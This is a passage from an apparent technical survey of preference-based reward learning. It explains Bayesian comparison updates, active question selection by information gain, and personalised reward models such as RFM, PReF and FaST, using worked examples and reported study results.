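The half-space rule assumes every answer is correct. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a porter with w = (0.2, 0.1) values the two runs at 2 and 1, and prefers A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. The other 27% of the time, the porter picks B, and the half-space rule would permanently exclude the porter's true weights.

A Bayesian learner lowers the probability of weights that fit an answer badly, but doesn't remove them. The update is the one from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with answers in place of actions. If the answers don't depend on one another, their probabilities multiply:

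```
p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × Πₖ 1 / (1 + exp(−w · Δₖ))
```

Suppose the learner starts with three equally likely candidates and the porter prefers A to B twice:

| Weights | Chance of preferring A | Probability at the start | After one answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 73% | 33% | 49% | 62% |
| (0.15, 0.15) | 50% | 33% | 33% | 29% |
| (0.1, 0.2) | 27% | 33% | 18% | 8% |

The last column is calculated as if the second answer were independent evidence. If the learner asked the same question twice in a row, the porter might repeat the first answer from memory, and the learner would then become too confident.

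In practice the weights can take any value, and the posterior has no convenient formula. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh represent it by 1,000 samples from a random walk, much as PolicyWalk does for demonstrations. They also limit the length of w to 1. As with demonstrations, the length partly describes how consistent the person is. The weights (2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1) rank all trajectories in the same order, but with (2, 1) the model predicts that the porter will almost never choose B over A.

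Some learners also accept "about equal" as an answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) adds a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person reliably notices. With δ = 1, the porter with weights (0.2, 0.1) would answer A 50% of the time, "about equal" 38% and B 12%. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) also allows "incomparable", for pairs in which each option is better in some respect.

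### Volume removal and information gain

Planning the best possible series of questions is computationally intractable, so most learners choose one question at a time. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues proposed to choose the pair whose answer would remove the most probability from the current belief. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write this rule, called volume removal, as maximising

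```
min { E[1 − P(first preferred | w)],  E[1 − P(second preferred | w)] }
```

The expectations are averages over the current belief about w. An answer multiplies the probability of each w by P(answer | w), so it removes a fraction 1 − P(answer | w) of that probability before the learner rescales the total to 1. The rule uses the smaller of the two expected fractions because the answer isn't known in advance. The two expected fractions always add up to 1, so the highest possible score is 0.5, which a pair reaches when both answers are equally likely under the current belief.

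A learner may be unable to predict the porter's answer because the weights are still uncertain, or because the porter would find the options hard to tell apart. *Asking Easy Questions* gives the example of a household robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal would have it ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, two speeds that are hard to tell apart.

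Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved that two identical trajectories reach the maximum score. Every w then loses half of its probability, and rescaling restores it. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice because its optimisation problem is hard, so the search usually finds a more useful question. Sadigh and colleagues had proved that choosing questions one at a time removes nearly as much volume as the best strategy, given a few times as many questions. But this doesn't ensure that the learner gains any information, since useless questions remove volume too.

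Bıyık, Palan and colleagues instead maximise the expected information gain:

```
gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ]
```

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew w, because of the person's own indecision. A good question has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person can give confidently.

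Suppose the robot has narrowed the porter's weights to (0.7, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7), with equal probability:

| Options | First preferred under (0.7, 0.3) | First preferred under (0.3, 0.7) | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 98% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.87 bits |
| (5.1, 4.9) or (4.9, 5.1) | 52% | 48% | 0.50 | 0.001 bits |
| (10, 0) or (10, 0) | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
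| (10, 0) or (0, 0) | 99.9% | 95% | 0.02 | 0.02 bits |

Volume removal can't distinguish the first three questions, although only the first is useful. Volume removal and information gain both reject the last question, whose answer the robot can already predict. The two rules take about the same amount of computation.

It also gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty, such as one for the person's time, the learner should stop when no question is expected to provide more information than its penalty. On average, a question becomes less informative as the learner finds out more, so waiting for better questions doesn't help.

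All this assumes that the goal is to learn the weights. Often the learner only needs to find the best behaviour, so it can leave some uncertainty about the weights unresolved. If both weights are nonnegative and w₁ is larger, A is the best of the robot's four policies, and more precise weights would not change that choice in this building. *APReL* therefore also includes rules for finding questions where choosing the wrong weights would lead to much worse behaviour.

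### How many questions people had to answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues compared the two rules with human participants. Fifteen people judged trajectories in simulations of driving and of a robot tossing an object into baskets, and 12 judged the movements of a real robot with an arm. Each answered 30 questions, half from each rule, without knowing which was which. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks, while volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart. In the two simulations, they then compared two trajectories, each optimised for the weights learned with one rule, and preferred the information-gain one. The researchers had asked them beforehand to rank the features, to encourage consistent answers. People who hadn't done this might give noisier answers.

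In the 2024 study by Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, ten people each answered 150 questions per task. The learned weights produced sensible driving after about 70 questions and reasonable tossing after about 100, which is a lot for four features. The study used volume removal and chose questions in batches of ten. Batching makes each question less well tailored to earlier answers but saves a lot of waiting. Optimising every question separately took 36 seconds per question in the driving simulation and 146 seconds in a swimming one, against about 3 seconds with batches. The slower method also searched a larger space of trajectories, so the times are not strictly comparable. The questions in a batch must also be chosen for variety, or all ten may be nearly the same. One method repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the less informative one.

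Two of the ten drivers seemed to care less about avoiding collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other mistook some of the collisions on the screen for near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The researchers suggest that such weights could correspond to more aggressive driving, but the second driver may have wanted the same thing as everyone else and misjudged what was on the screen.

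### Starting from demonstrations

A learner can use demonstrations to narrow the weights before it collects any comparisons. Palan and colleagues did this in 2019, and Bıyık and colleagues developed the approach in 2022. As *APReL* describes the method, the learner first applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to the demonstrations, then uses the result as its prior for the comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it is best to collect demonstrations first and comparisons second. This makes sense because the learner can then choose comparisons that address what the demonstrations left uncertain.

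When the porter demonstrated A, the sign of the weight on distance depended entirely on the prior. Asking the porter to compare A with B would be pointless, since the demonstration already implies the answer. It would be better to ask about two runs that save the same time, with totals (8, 5) and (8, 2). If the porter prefers the first, the weight on distance is positive and the fan shrinks from 135 degrees to 45. This works less well if the porter demonstrated badly, because the learner then has to use its first questions to correct a misleading prior.

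### Cutting planes and invented trajectories

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, return to half-spaces and choose each question geometrically. Their learner keeps the whole region of feasible weights, computes a point near its centre, and asks a question whose plane passes through that point. Either answer then removes a substantial part of the region. With n features, the method needs on the order of

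```
n log κ,   where κ = nR / ε
```

questions. R is the size of the initial region and ε is the error that the designer will tolerate. Making the weights ten times as precise therefore adds a fixed number of questions per feature. If two weights are nonnegative, their direction lies somewhere in a 90-degree fan. Halving the fan with each answer leaves less than a tenth of a degree after ten questions.

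The learner has to choose Δ freely to put the plane exactly where it is needed, but real trajectories may not offer the right difference. Shi and Knox therefore make up the options, which they compare to asking "would you rather" questions. The porter might have to choose between a run that saves 7 units of time and keeps no distance, and one that saves 5 units of time and keeps 4.8 units of distance, even if no robot could produce either. They suggest rounding the numbers to make them easier to read, but the porter still has to understand what a unit of each feature would be like in the corridor.

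The count also holds only if the answers are correct. The porter with weights (0.2, 0.1) has a direction about 27 degrees above the time axis. The first question compares A with B, which splits the fan at 45 degrees, and the porter answers it wrongly 27% of the time. After a wrong answer, the learner would keep only directions between 45 and 90 degrees. Later correct answers would narrow that range towards 45 degrees, where the weights are equal, but the learner could never get closer than that to the porter's true direction.

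Shi and Knox say their constraints have the advantage of never conflicting. Each plane passes through the region of weights that are still possible, so some weights remain possible whichever answer the porter gives. But if the porter makes a mistake, no contradiction will reveal it.

Later questions are harder to answer correctly because the options become closer in value. After a correct first answer, the learner splits the fan at 22.5 degrees, and the porter answers that question correctly only 52% of the time. A majority vote would need roughly 1,600 repetitions to be 95% reliable, but a mistake at this point adds only about 4 degrees of error. Early mistakes cause the largest errors, but a Bayesian learner could recover from them. Shi and Knox develop the theory but don't test it on people.

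Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested a related method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. It also uses invented feature totals, but each pair differs in at most two features, which should make the choice easier. When the method assumes error-free answers, it uses linear programming to find the largest and smallest reward difference that any feasible weights assign to a pair. If these have the same sign, all feasible weights agree on the answer, so there is no need to ask. Among the remaining pairs, the method favours the one with the widest gap between the two values.

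The researchers tested the method on simulations of pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway driving. The learned rewards matched or outperformed those from methods that used questions about real trajectories. The answers came from a known reward function or a language model, so the results don't establish how well people can compare invented totals.

### Designing an environment for the question

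Another option is to keep the trajectories realistic and change their surroundings. If the shortest corridor in a hospital is also the emptiest, a porter who cares about time and one who cares about distance will choose the same route. To distinguish the two porters, the robot needs a building where the shortest corridor is crowded.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) searches for such environments in simulation. Its learner draws weight vectors from its current belief, keeps a varied subset, and plans the best trajectory for each. It then picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. An outer search changes the environment and repeats the process, using the results so far to choose the next one. The features it changes include the wind in Lunar Lander, the positions of objects on a table that a robot reaches across, and the road surfaces on a delivery route.

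Tung and colleagues measured accuracy by the correlation between the learned and true rewards over a grid of feature values. With simulated users, CRED reached 0.998 in Lunar Lander, 0.979 in the table task and 0.906 in the delivery task. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions in Lunar Lander and 10 in the table task. A method that explored around the best trajectory for its average weights levelled off at about 0.6. Removing either the varied weights or the environment search from CRED made learning slower or less accurate.

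Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task. CRED's median correlation was 0.97 in the table task and 0.78 in the delivery task. Random trajectories in randomly varied environments gave 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference in the table task was not statistically significant. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. Tung and colleagues had told participants what to prefer, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from electronics, so that there would be a true reward to compare with. Recovering an assigned preference is probably easier than recovering one that a person has never put into words, so the six questions are hard to compare with the 70 or 100 in the earlier study.

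### Comparing whole policies

A single trajectory can misrepresent a policy that involves chance. One policy might produce good and bad runs at random while another is always mediocre, and comparing one run of each won't show which policy someone prefers. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) therefore ask users to compare whole policies. They assume the features and transition probabilities are known, but not the weights.

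A choice between policies A and B shows which is better but not by how much. To find that out, Shao and colleagues mix one of them with a policy that is worth nothing under any weights, and adjust the mixture until the person can't tell the options apart. The delivery robot's policy D, at (0, 0), can play this role. Suppose the porter's weights are (0.7, 0.3), which makes A worth 7 and B worth 3, and the porter notices differences larger than 0.1:

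| Share of runs with A (otherwise D) | Value of the mixture | Porter's answer when offered B, worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.50 | Prefers the mixture |
| 25% | 1.75 | Prefers B |
| 37.5% | 2.63 | Prefers B |
| 43.75% | 3.06 | Can't tell |

B is therefore worth about 0.44 times as much as A, so w₂ is about 0.44 times w₁, close to the true ratio of 0.43. With k features, the method repeats this search for up to k − 1 further policies, chosen so that their feature expectations point in sufficiently different directions. In total, it needs on the order of k log(k/ε) questions, where ε is the smallest difference the person notices.

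The bound on how much value the final policy loses grows with the cube root of ε. To halve the bound, the person would have to notice differences eight times smaller. The analysis assumes that people never make mistakes about differences larger than ε.

Nobody can judge a policy from a table of action probabilities, but people can compare small sets of trajectories with a probability attached to each. Shao and colleagues show that at most k + 1 trajectories, with suitable probabilities, can reproduce a policy's feature expectations exactly. For example, a traveller going to the airport could compare a train that always takes an hour with a drive that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise. With a linear reward only the averages matter, so the drive is better because it takes 54 minutes on average.

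### What an answer measures

In the tossing study, some people who wanted the object in the far basket preferred a long throw that missed to a short throw that landed in the near basket. They explained that the long throw was at least an attempt. They seem to have judged the decision behind the throw more than its result, whereas the methods above assume that people compare the rewards collected in the trajectories.

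The difference matters most when the learner shows short clips. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe two main models of how people might judge a clip (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Under the partial-return model, people add up the reward within the clip. Under the regret model, they judge how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

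```
partial return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)
regret         = Σ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]
```

V*(s) is the most reward still available from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the most available after taking action a there. If the environment is deterministic, a clip's regret equals V* at its start, minus the reward collected during the clip, minus V* at its end.

Suppose the porter gives time saved a weight of 1 and watches two clips that start from the same place and keep the same distance from people. In clip 1, the robot saves 3 units of time but finishes in a dead end, from which it can save only 2 more. In clip 2, it saves 1 unit and finishes beside a lift, from which it can save 6 more. The best possible total is 7, so clip 1 has a regret of 2 and clip 2 has none. With Bradley–Terry noise, a porter who judges by partial return picks clip 1 about 88% of the time, while one who judges by regret picks clip 2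 about 88% of the time.

A learner that assumes the wrong model can get the sign of a weight wrong. If the porter picks clip 2 and the learner assumes partial return, it concludes that w · (−2, 0) > 0, so the porter must dislike saving time. Assuming regret would avoid this error but complicates the geometry. The constraint becomes

```
w · Δ + V*(end of preferred clip; w) − V*(end of other clip; w) > 0
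```

V* depends on w, because the best behaviour after a clip ends depends on what the person values. The feasible weights therefore need not form a half-space. The learner also has to estimate V* for every w it considers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use successor features to do this.

Showing complete runs from the same start removes the problem in tasks without chance, because no reward remains after the runs end. The models can still disagree when chance affects the outcome. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way.

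Knox and others found in 2022 that the regret model predicted people's choices better and led to better rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked whether people could instead be influenced to answer as a chosen model assumes. Participants learned the rules and rewards of a simple delivery game and then compared pairs of paths. Some saw each path's partial return or regret on the screen, some learned to calculate one of these quantities, and others only saw a reworded question. The reworded question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

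| Intervention | Target model | Answers moved towards the model | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
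| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the quantities on screen had a clear effect, but it requires knowing the reward that the learner is trying to find. Training is more practical, but calculating regret is tiring, and the researchers suspect that fatigue is why regret training didn't carry over to a new game. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained participants in the new game already followed the regret model more closely than trained participants followed partial return. Because regret seems to come naturally to people, it may often be easier to change the preference model the learner assumes than to retrain people.

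The training and question-wording groups had only nine or ten people per condition, so the smaller effects are uncertain. All participants worked with a reward that the researchers had taught them, so the experiments can show that training changes how people turn a known reward into answers, but not whether it would also change their answers when the values are their own.

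## Learning shared features and one weight vector per person

Chatbot developers also learn from comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. They usually use one reward model for everyone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A chatbot that always gives the first response disappoints 49% of people, and one that alternates between the two disappoints everyone about half the time.

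Training a separate reward model for each person would take far more comparisons than most people would make. With a linear reward, many people's comparisons can determine the shared features, so each new person only has to make enough comparisons to determine a short weight vector.

### The reward-feature model

In Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model (RFM), the reward of response y to prompt x for person h is

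```
r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)
```

Everyone shares φ, a language model whose last layer outputs d numbers instead of text. Each person h has their own weight vector w_h, and the Bradley–Terry model again links rewards to answers.

The first stage uses comparisons from a group of raters, with a label showing who gave each answer. Gradient descent adjusts the network and all the raters' weights together to make the recorded answers probable, without anyone specifying what the features should be.

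In the second stage, a new user answers some comparisons. The learner freezes φ and fits only w, by minimising the sum over answers of

```
log(1 + exp(−w · Δ))
```

where Δ is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. This is logistic regression, and it is a convex problem, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one. To see why, move w in any direction v. The curvature of the loss from one answer is p(1 − p)(v · Δ)², where p is the predicted chance of that answer. This is never negative, and neither is a sum of such terms, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a bad solution.

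The first stage has no such guarantee, because it multiplies two unknowns. Suppose there is one feature, which differs by a between two responses, and one rater with weight b. Setting a = 2 and b = 2 gives the rater's choice a probability of 98%, and so does setting a = −2 and b = −2. At the midpoint, a and b are both zero and the probability is 50%. The loss is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it is not convex.

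Methods based on successor features can then turn w into a policy.

### How many answers a new user has to give

Barreto and colleagues tested RFM mainly on simulated people. They computed 13 features of a response, such as its length and its proportion of adverbs. Each simulated person liked or disliked each feature and always chose the response with the higher total. Sixty of these raters judged about 60,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. RFM learned 32 features of its own without seeing the original 13, and then adapted to 500 new simulated users:

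| Answers from each new user | Accuracy on new comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A standard reward model, which treats all users alike, scored 62.6% without any answers from them. RFM did worse than this after five answers and better after ten. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a probability distribution over a new user's weights to account for the uncertainty that so few answers leave.

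The rater labels were essential. When Barreto and colleagues fitted new weights on the standard model's features, using ten answers from each user, accuracy was only 62.9%. Training on everyone's answers as if they came from one person had evidently not produced features that distinguish people. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two older language models, did no better than chance with the ten answers in their prompt.

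Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models to simulate users, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on the PersonalLLM dataset. They trained RFM on all but one of these simulated users and adapted it to the last with 50 answers. RFM matched or beat the standard model in most cases. The reward models had learned from real people's choices, but each represents an average over many people.

### PReF

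*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF, a model of the same kind, at about the same time. PReF arranges the raters' answers in a table with one row per person and one column per comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of each answer are the dot product of that person's weights and that comparison's feature differences. With 1,000 people, 1,000 comparisons and six features, 12,000 numbers therefore determine a million log-odds.

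The learner has only the answers to work from, and many cells in the table may be empty. PReF starts with a singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the table. It then adjusts the weights and features to fit the answers, with a penalty on large weights. Without the decomposition as a starting point, the results varied much more between training runs.

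For a new user, PReF fits the weights by logistic regression and presents the comparisons whose answers are most uncertain. With 15 answers, it performed as well as random selection did with more than 40.

This approach needs many people to judge the same pairs, and few datasets have such overlap. PRISM, for example, contains the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries, but they judged responses to different prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the participants' missing answers. They also created Attributes, a dataset of 84 users simulated by a language model, each with two traits, such as a preference for concise responses. On both datasets, PReF predicted choices better than a single shared reward model after only a few answers from a user, while separate models for each user needed about 25 times as many answers to match PReF. Variational preference learning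 (VPL), which uses a neural network to encode a user's earlier answers, did as well as PReF after five answers but slightly worse after 20.

Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons to set their weights, then 15 more between GPT-4o's default response and a version tailored to them. They preferred the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The features came from the simulated Attributes users, so they carried over to real people to some extent. But the volunteers may have had similar tastes. If most liked more detail than GPT-4o provides by default, one set of weights for everyone might have won just as often. Offering volunteers responses tailored to someone else would have tested this.

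### FaST

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) obtains its features without a group of raters. Every user completes the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible responses. GPT-4o reads the questions and responses, but not anyone's choices, and proposes 20 named features, such as how humorous a response is. A smaller language model then scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature. The final score is the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

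Only the 20 weights depend on the user. Because there are more than two options, the probability of choosing a response is exp(reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting the weights is still a convex problem.

GPT-4o simulated all the users. In one dataset, DnD, ten fantasy characters each choose among three actions in a role-playing game. In the other, ELIP, eight users choose among four explanations, and they differ in the level of expertise, detail and humour they want. FaST learned from 64 answers per user in DnD and 50 in ELIP:

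| Method | Accuracy, DnD | Accuracy, ELIP |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Language model with the user's answers in its prompt | 45.5% | 30.0% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| FaST | 69.4% | 75.3% |

The separate reward models fitted at least 96% of their training answers, which suggests they had largely memorised those answers. FaST has too few parameters to memorise its training answers, and its accuracy on ELIP held up with only 16 answers per user. However, GPT-4o wrote the responses, made the choices and proposed the features, so it may be better at proposing features for users it simulates than for real people.

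### Do individual weights help real people?

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. They had trained one chatbot on all the PRISM preferences pooled together. A second, personalized chatbot also had a learned weight vector for each participant, although these weights combined shared inputs to the chatbot instead of reward features. Participants liked the personalized chatbot's first response best in 31.8% of trials and the pooled chatbot's in 28.5%. After longer conversations, they rated the personalized chatbot only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Most of the improvement over an ordinary chatbot came from training on the pooled preferences.

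The study also suggests caution about simulated users. When GPT-4o simulated each participant and ranked the same four conversations, it picked that person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users reproduced the chatbots' overall popularity fairly well, so they are better suited to comparing average quality than to testing personalisation.

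Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested the individual weights directly. They write each person's weights as a shared part plus an individual part:

```
w_h = w_shared + δ_h
```

They fitted this model to real people's answers from PRISM and from a larger dataset, Community Alignment. Removing the individual parts should lower accuracy on new comparisons if those parts capture anything useful, but on Community Alignment it changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the typical person had judged 225 pairs. On both datasets, people's own weights predicted their choices about as well as another person's weights did. For 60 new users, individual weights fitted to between 5 and 50 answers were never more accurate than the shared weights, and with 5 answers they were about one percentage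 point less accurate.

The method did find individual preferences that the researchers had planted in the data. But they planted these preferences as directions in the fixed embeddings, the lists of numbers that the method uses to represent responses. Real people may care about things that these embeddings don't represent well. RFM might find those preferences because it retrains the whole network.

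Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the published code for LoRe, another method with shared features and individual weights. The code left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected responses, so a model could recognise them by their formatting. Fixing the error reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

### Criteria that no rater had

RFM and PReF assume that a new user's reward lies in the span of the raters' rewards, meaning it is a weighted sum of them. The new user doesn't have to resemble any particular rater. Suppose one rater likes short, friendly responses and another likes short, unfriendly ones. Half the difference between their rewards is a preference for friendliness alone, which neither rater has. Subtracting one reward from the other requires a negative weight, which LoRe doesn't allow. On simulated users with opposing tastes, Eldagla and colleagues' method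 reached 89% accuracy with a single feature, while LoRe was at chance.

But if no rater cared whether a response cites its sources, the training data would not lead the model to learn a feature for it. Suppose the only features are brevity and friendliness, and a new user always picks the response with sources. The user compares ten pairs of equally friendly responses, and the response with sources is one unit longer in eight pairs and one unit shorter in the other two. Logistic regression gives brevity a weight of −1.39, which predicts that the user prefers the longer response 80% of the time. If the user later compares a short response with sources and a long one without them, the model will wrongly favour the long one. A thousand more answers in the same proportions would lead to the same weight.

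Barreto and colleagues tested a milder mismatch, in which each of the 13 features was more or less popular among the raters than among the new users. RFM lost some accuracy, but much less than the standard model. Both groups still judged responses by the same features, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a feature is missing.

The best protection is probably a larger and more varied group of raters. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's error on the whole population can exceed its error on the training data. Part of the bound comes from differences between people, and more answers from the same raters don't reduce that part. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest with one answer from each rater, although in practice the model needs several answers per rater to fit each person's weights.

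FaST has a different version of the problem, in which each user's reward must be a weighted sum of the features that GPT-4o listed, regardless of other people's preferences.

### People with rare criteria

A criterion can appear in the training data and still not become a feature. Suppose 99 raters care only about brevity, one cares only about sources, and the model can learn only one feature. If the two qualities vary independently across the comparisons, factorising the raters' log-odds would produce a feature for brevity unless the last rater's preference was about ten times as strong as everyone else's. A second feature would capture sources, but every extra feature adds a weight to estimate for each new user. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six features.

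Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured how several personalised reward models treat people with uncommon preferences. They did not test RFM, PReF or FaST, but the models they did test also learn from everyone's answers together. They used PersonalLLM, where the minority was the 15% of users with the least common preferences, and DSP, where they assigned 15% of users to three rare preference types:

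| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

GPO predicts choices from a user's earlier answers, and P-RLHF learns an embedding for each user. GPO's 34% accuracy for minority users is worse than guessing between two options, so it tended to predict the opposite of what they wanted. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy for minority users to the training loss, which adds up errors over all answers and so mostly reflects common preferences.

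Their method, PAFO, trains a specialised model for each group and then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's predictions for its own group. This improved results for minority users and barely worsened them for the others. On PersonalLLM, however, the single model kept only part of the improvement achieved by the minority specialist, which reached 86.7% on minority users. Training PAFO also requires knowing which group each user belongs to.

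FaST fits each user separately, so common preferences can't override rare ones. One of its simulated users is Grog, a half-orc barbarian who likes direct and aggressive action. GPT-4o had written few options that suited him. A language model judge rated the ones he picked 2.87 out of 5 on average for how well they fitted his character. FaST learned from those choices and generated new actions that scored 3.30. This improvement was larger than the average across all ten characters, presumably because the named features covered what made Grog unusual.

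### Checking named and learned features

Anyone can check a feature called "humour" by reading a few responses and seeing whether the funnier ones score higher. Thonet and colleagues suggest telling users which features influence their chatbot and letting them switch some off. The weights still need careful interpretation, because if the humorous responses in a questionnaire are also the simplest, we can't tell from a user's answers which quality they like.

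Learned features are harder to check because rotating them and everyone's weights together changes no prediction, as with learned successor features. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the components of such models make sense to people. It adds that sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into more readable parts, may find features unrelated to preferences.

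Another option is to label the features after training. Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the responses that scored highest and lowest on each learned dimension. It produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which closely matched the traits of the simulated users.

However, labels can depend on the method that produces them. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write pairs of responses that differed in one quality, and used the average difference between the embeddings as the direction for that quality. For creativity, the two models' directions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. For repetition, the similarity was −0.25, so the same reward could appear to increase with repetition based on one model's examples and decrease based on the other's.

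Naming the features also makes it easier to notice when one is missing. A user who cares about sources could read FaST's 20 features and see that none of them is about sources. With RFM's 32 unnamed features, the user would see only that the chatbot kept choosing the wrong responses.

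## Features the teacher neglected or the learner lacks

A learner can give the wrong weight to a feature it already represents because the person was focused on something else while teaching. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone guiding a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The learner may infer that this distance doesn't matter, and the robot may later carry coffee right beside the laptop. Merker and colleagues call such a feature underspecified, meaning that it matters to the person but their teaching didn't reliably reflect it.

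### Neglect or indifference

Suppose the porter steers the delivery robot through ten runs. Time saved is nearly the same in all of them, but the distance kept from people varies widely. The porter may not care about distance, or may care but have been too busy steering to control it. Merker and colleagues describe both cases by adding an attention level β for each feature to the maximum-entropy model:

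```
P(ζ) ∝ exp( β₁ w₁ f₁(ζ) + β₂ w₂ f₂(ζ) )
```

If either β₂ or w₂ is zero, distance drops out of the formula. The indifferent porter and the distracted one then produce the same kinds of runs, so the learner can't tell the two apart from more runs of the same sort and has to ask.

To decide what to ask about, the learner measures how much each feature's total varies across the demonstrations. Some features vary a lot even when the teacher attends to them, so Merker and colleagues simulate a teacher for each possible subset of features, who attends only to that subset, and record how much each feature varies with and without attention. If a variance of 6 is ten times as likely when the teacher neglects the feature, and neglect and attention were equally probable beforehand, the probability of neglect is 10/11, or 91%. The method scores every possible set of neglected features this way and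 picks the most probable one.

Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, and a feature that nobody cares about will also vary widely. The language model GPT-5.2 therefore first reads the task description and removes features a typical person wouldn't consider necessary, such as the distance to an apple on the table.

The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When the learner fits the weights, it assumes the teacher paid close attention to that feature in the new demonstrations and little attention to it in the old ones. It assumes the reverse for the other features.

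In simulation, asking about the detected features generally worked better than asking about random ones. The gain was small for the height of the cup above the table, because trajectories that did well on the other three features often kept the cup low even when height was neglected.

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand. Before each set of three demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed how it would currently do the task, or named the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues scored the learned reward by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new demonstrations raised this score by 0.021 when the robot had named the feature, but lowered it by 0.018 when it had given no guidance and by 0.016 when it had shown its own attempt.

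Most of the benefit came from how the learner interpreted the demonstrations. Without the attention levels, the demonstrations that followed a named feature also made the reward worse by 0.017. When all three conditions used attention levels, they no longer differed significantly. But a learner can justify those levels only if it has told the person which feature to focus on. Participants who watched the robot's own attempt often misjudged which feature it had got wrong.

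Naming a feature could also cause misunderstanding. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the arm as far away as they could. Others demonstrated a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer than in their other demonstrations. Participants found the task about equally demanding in all three conditions and did not clearly prefer any of them.

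### Rebuilding the prior block by block

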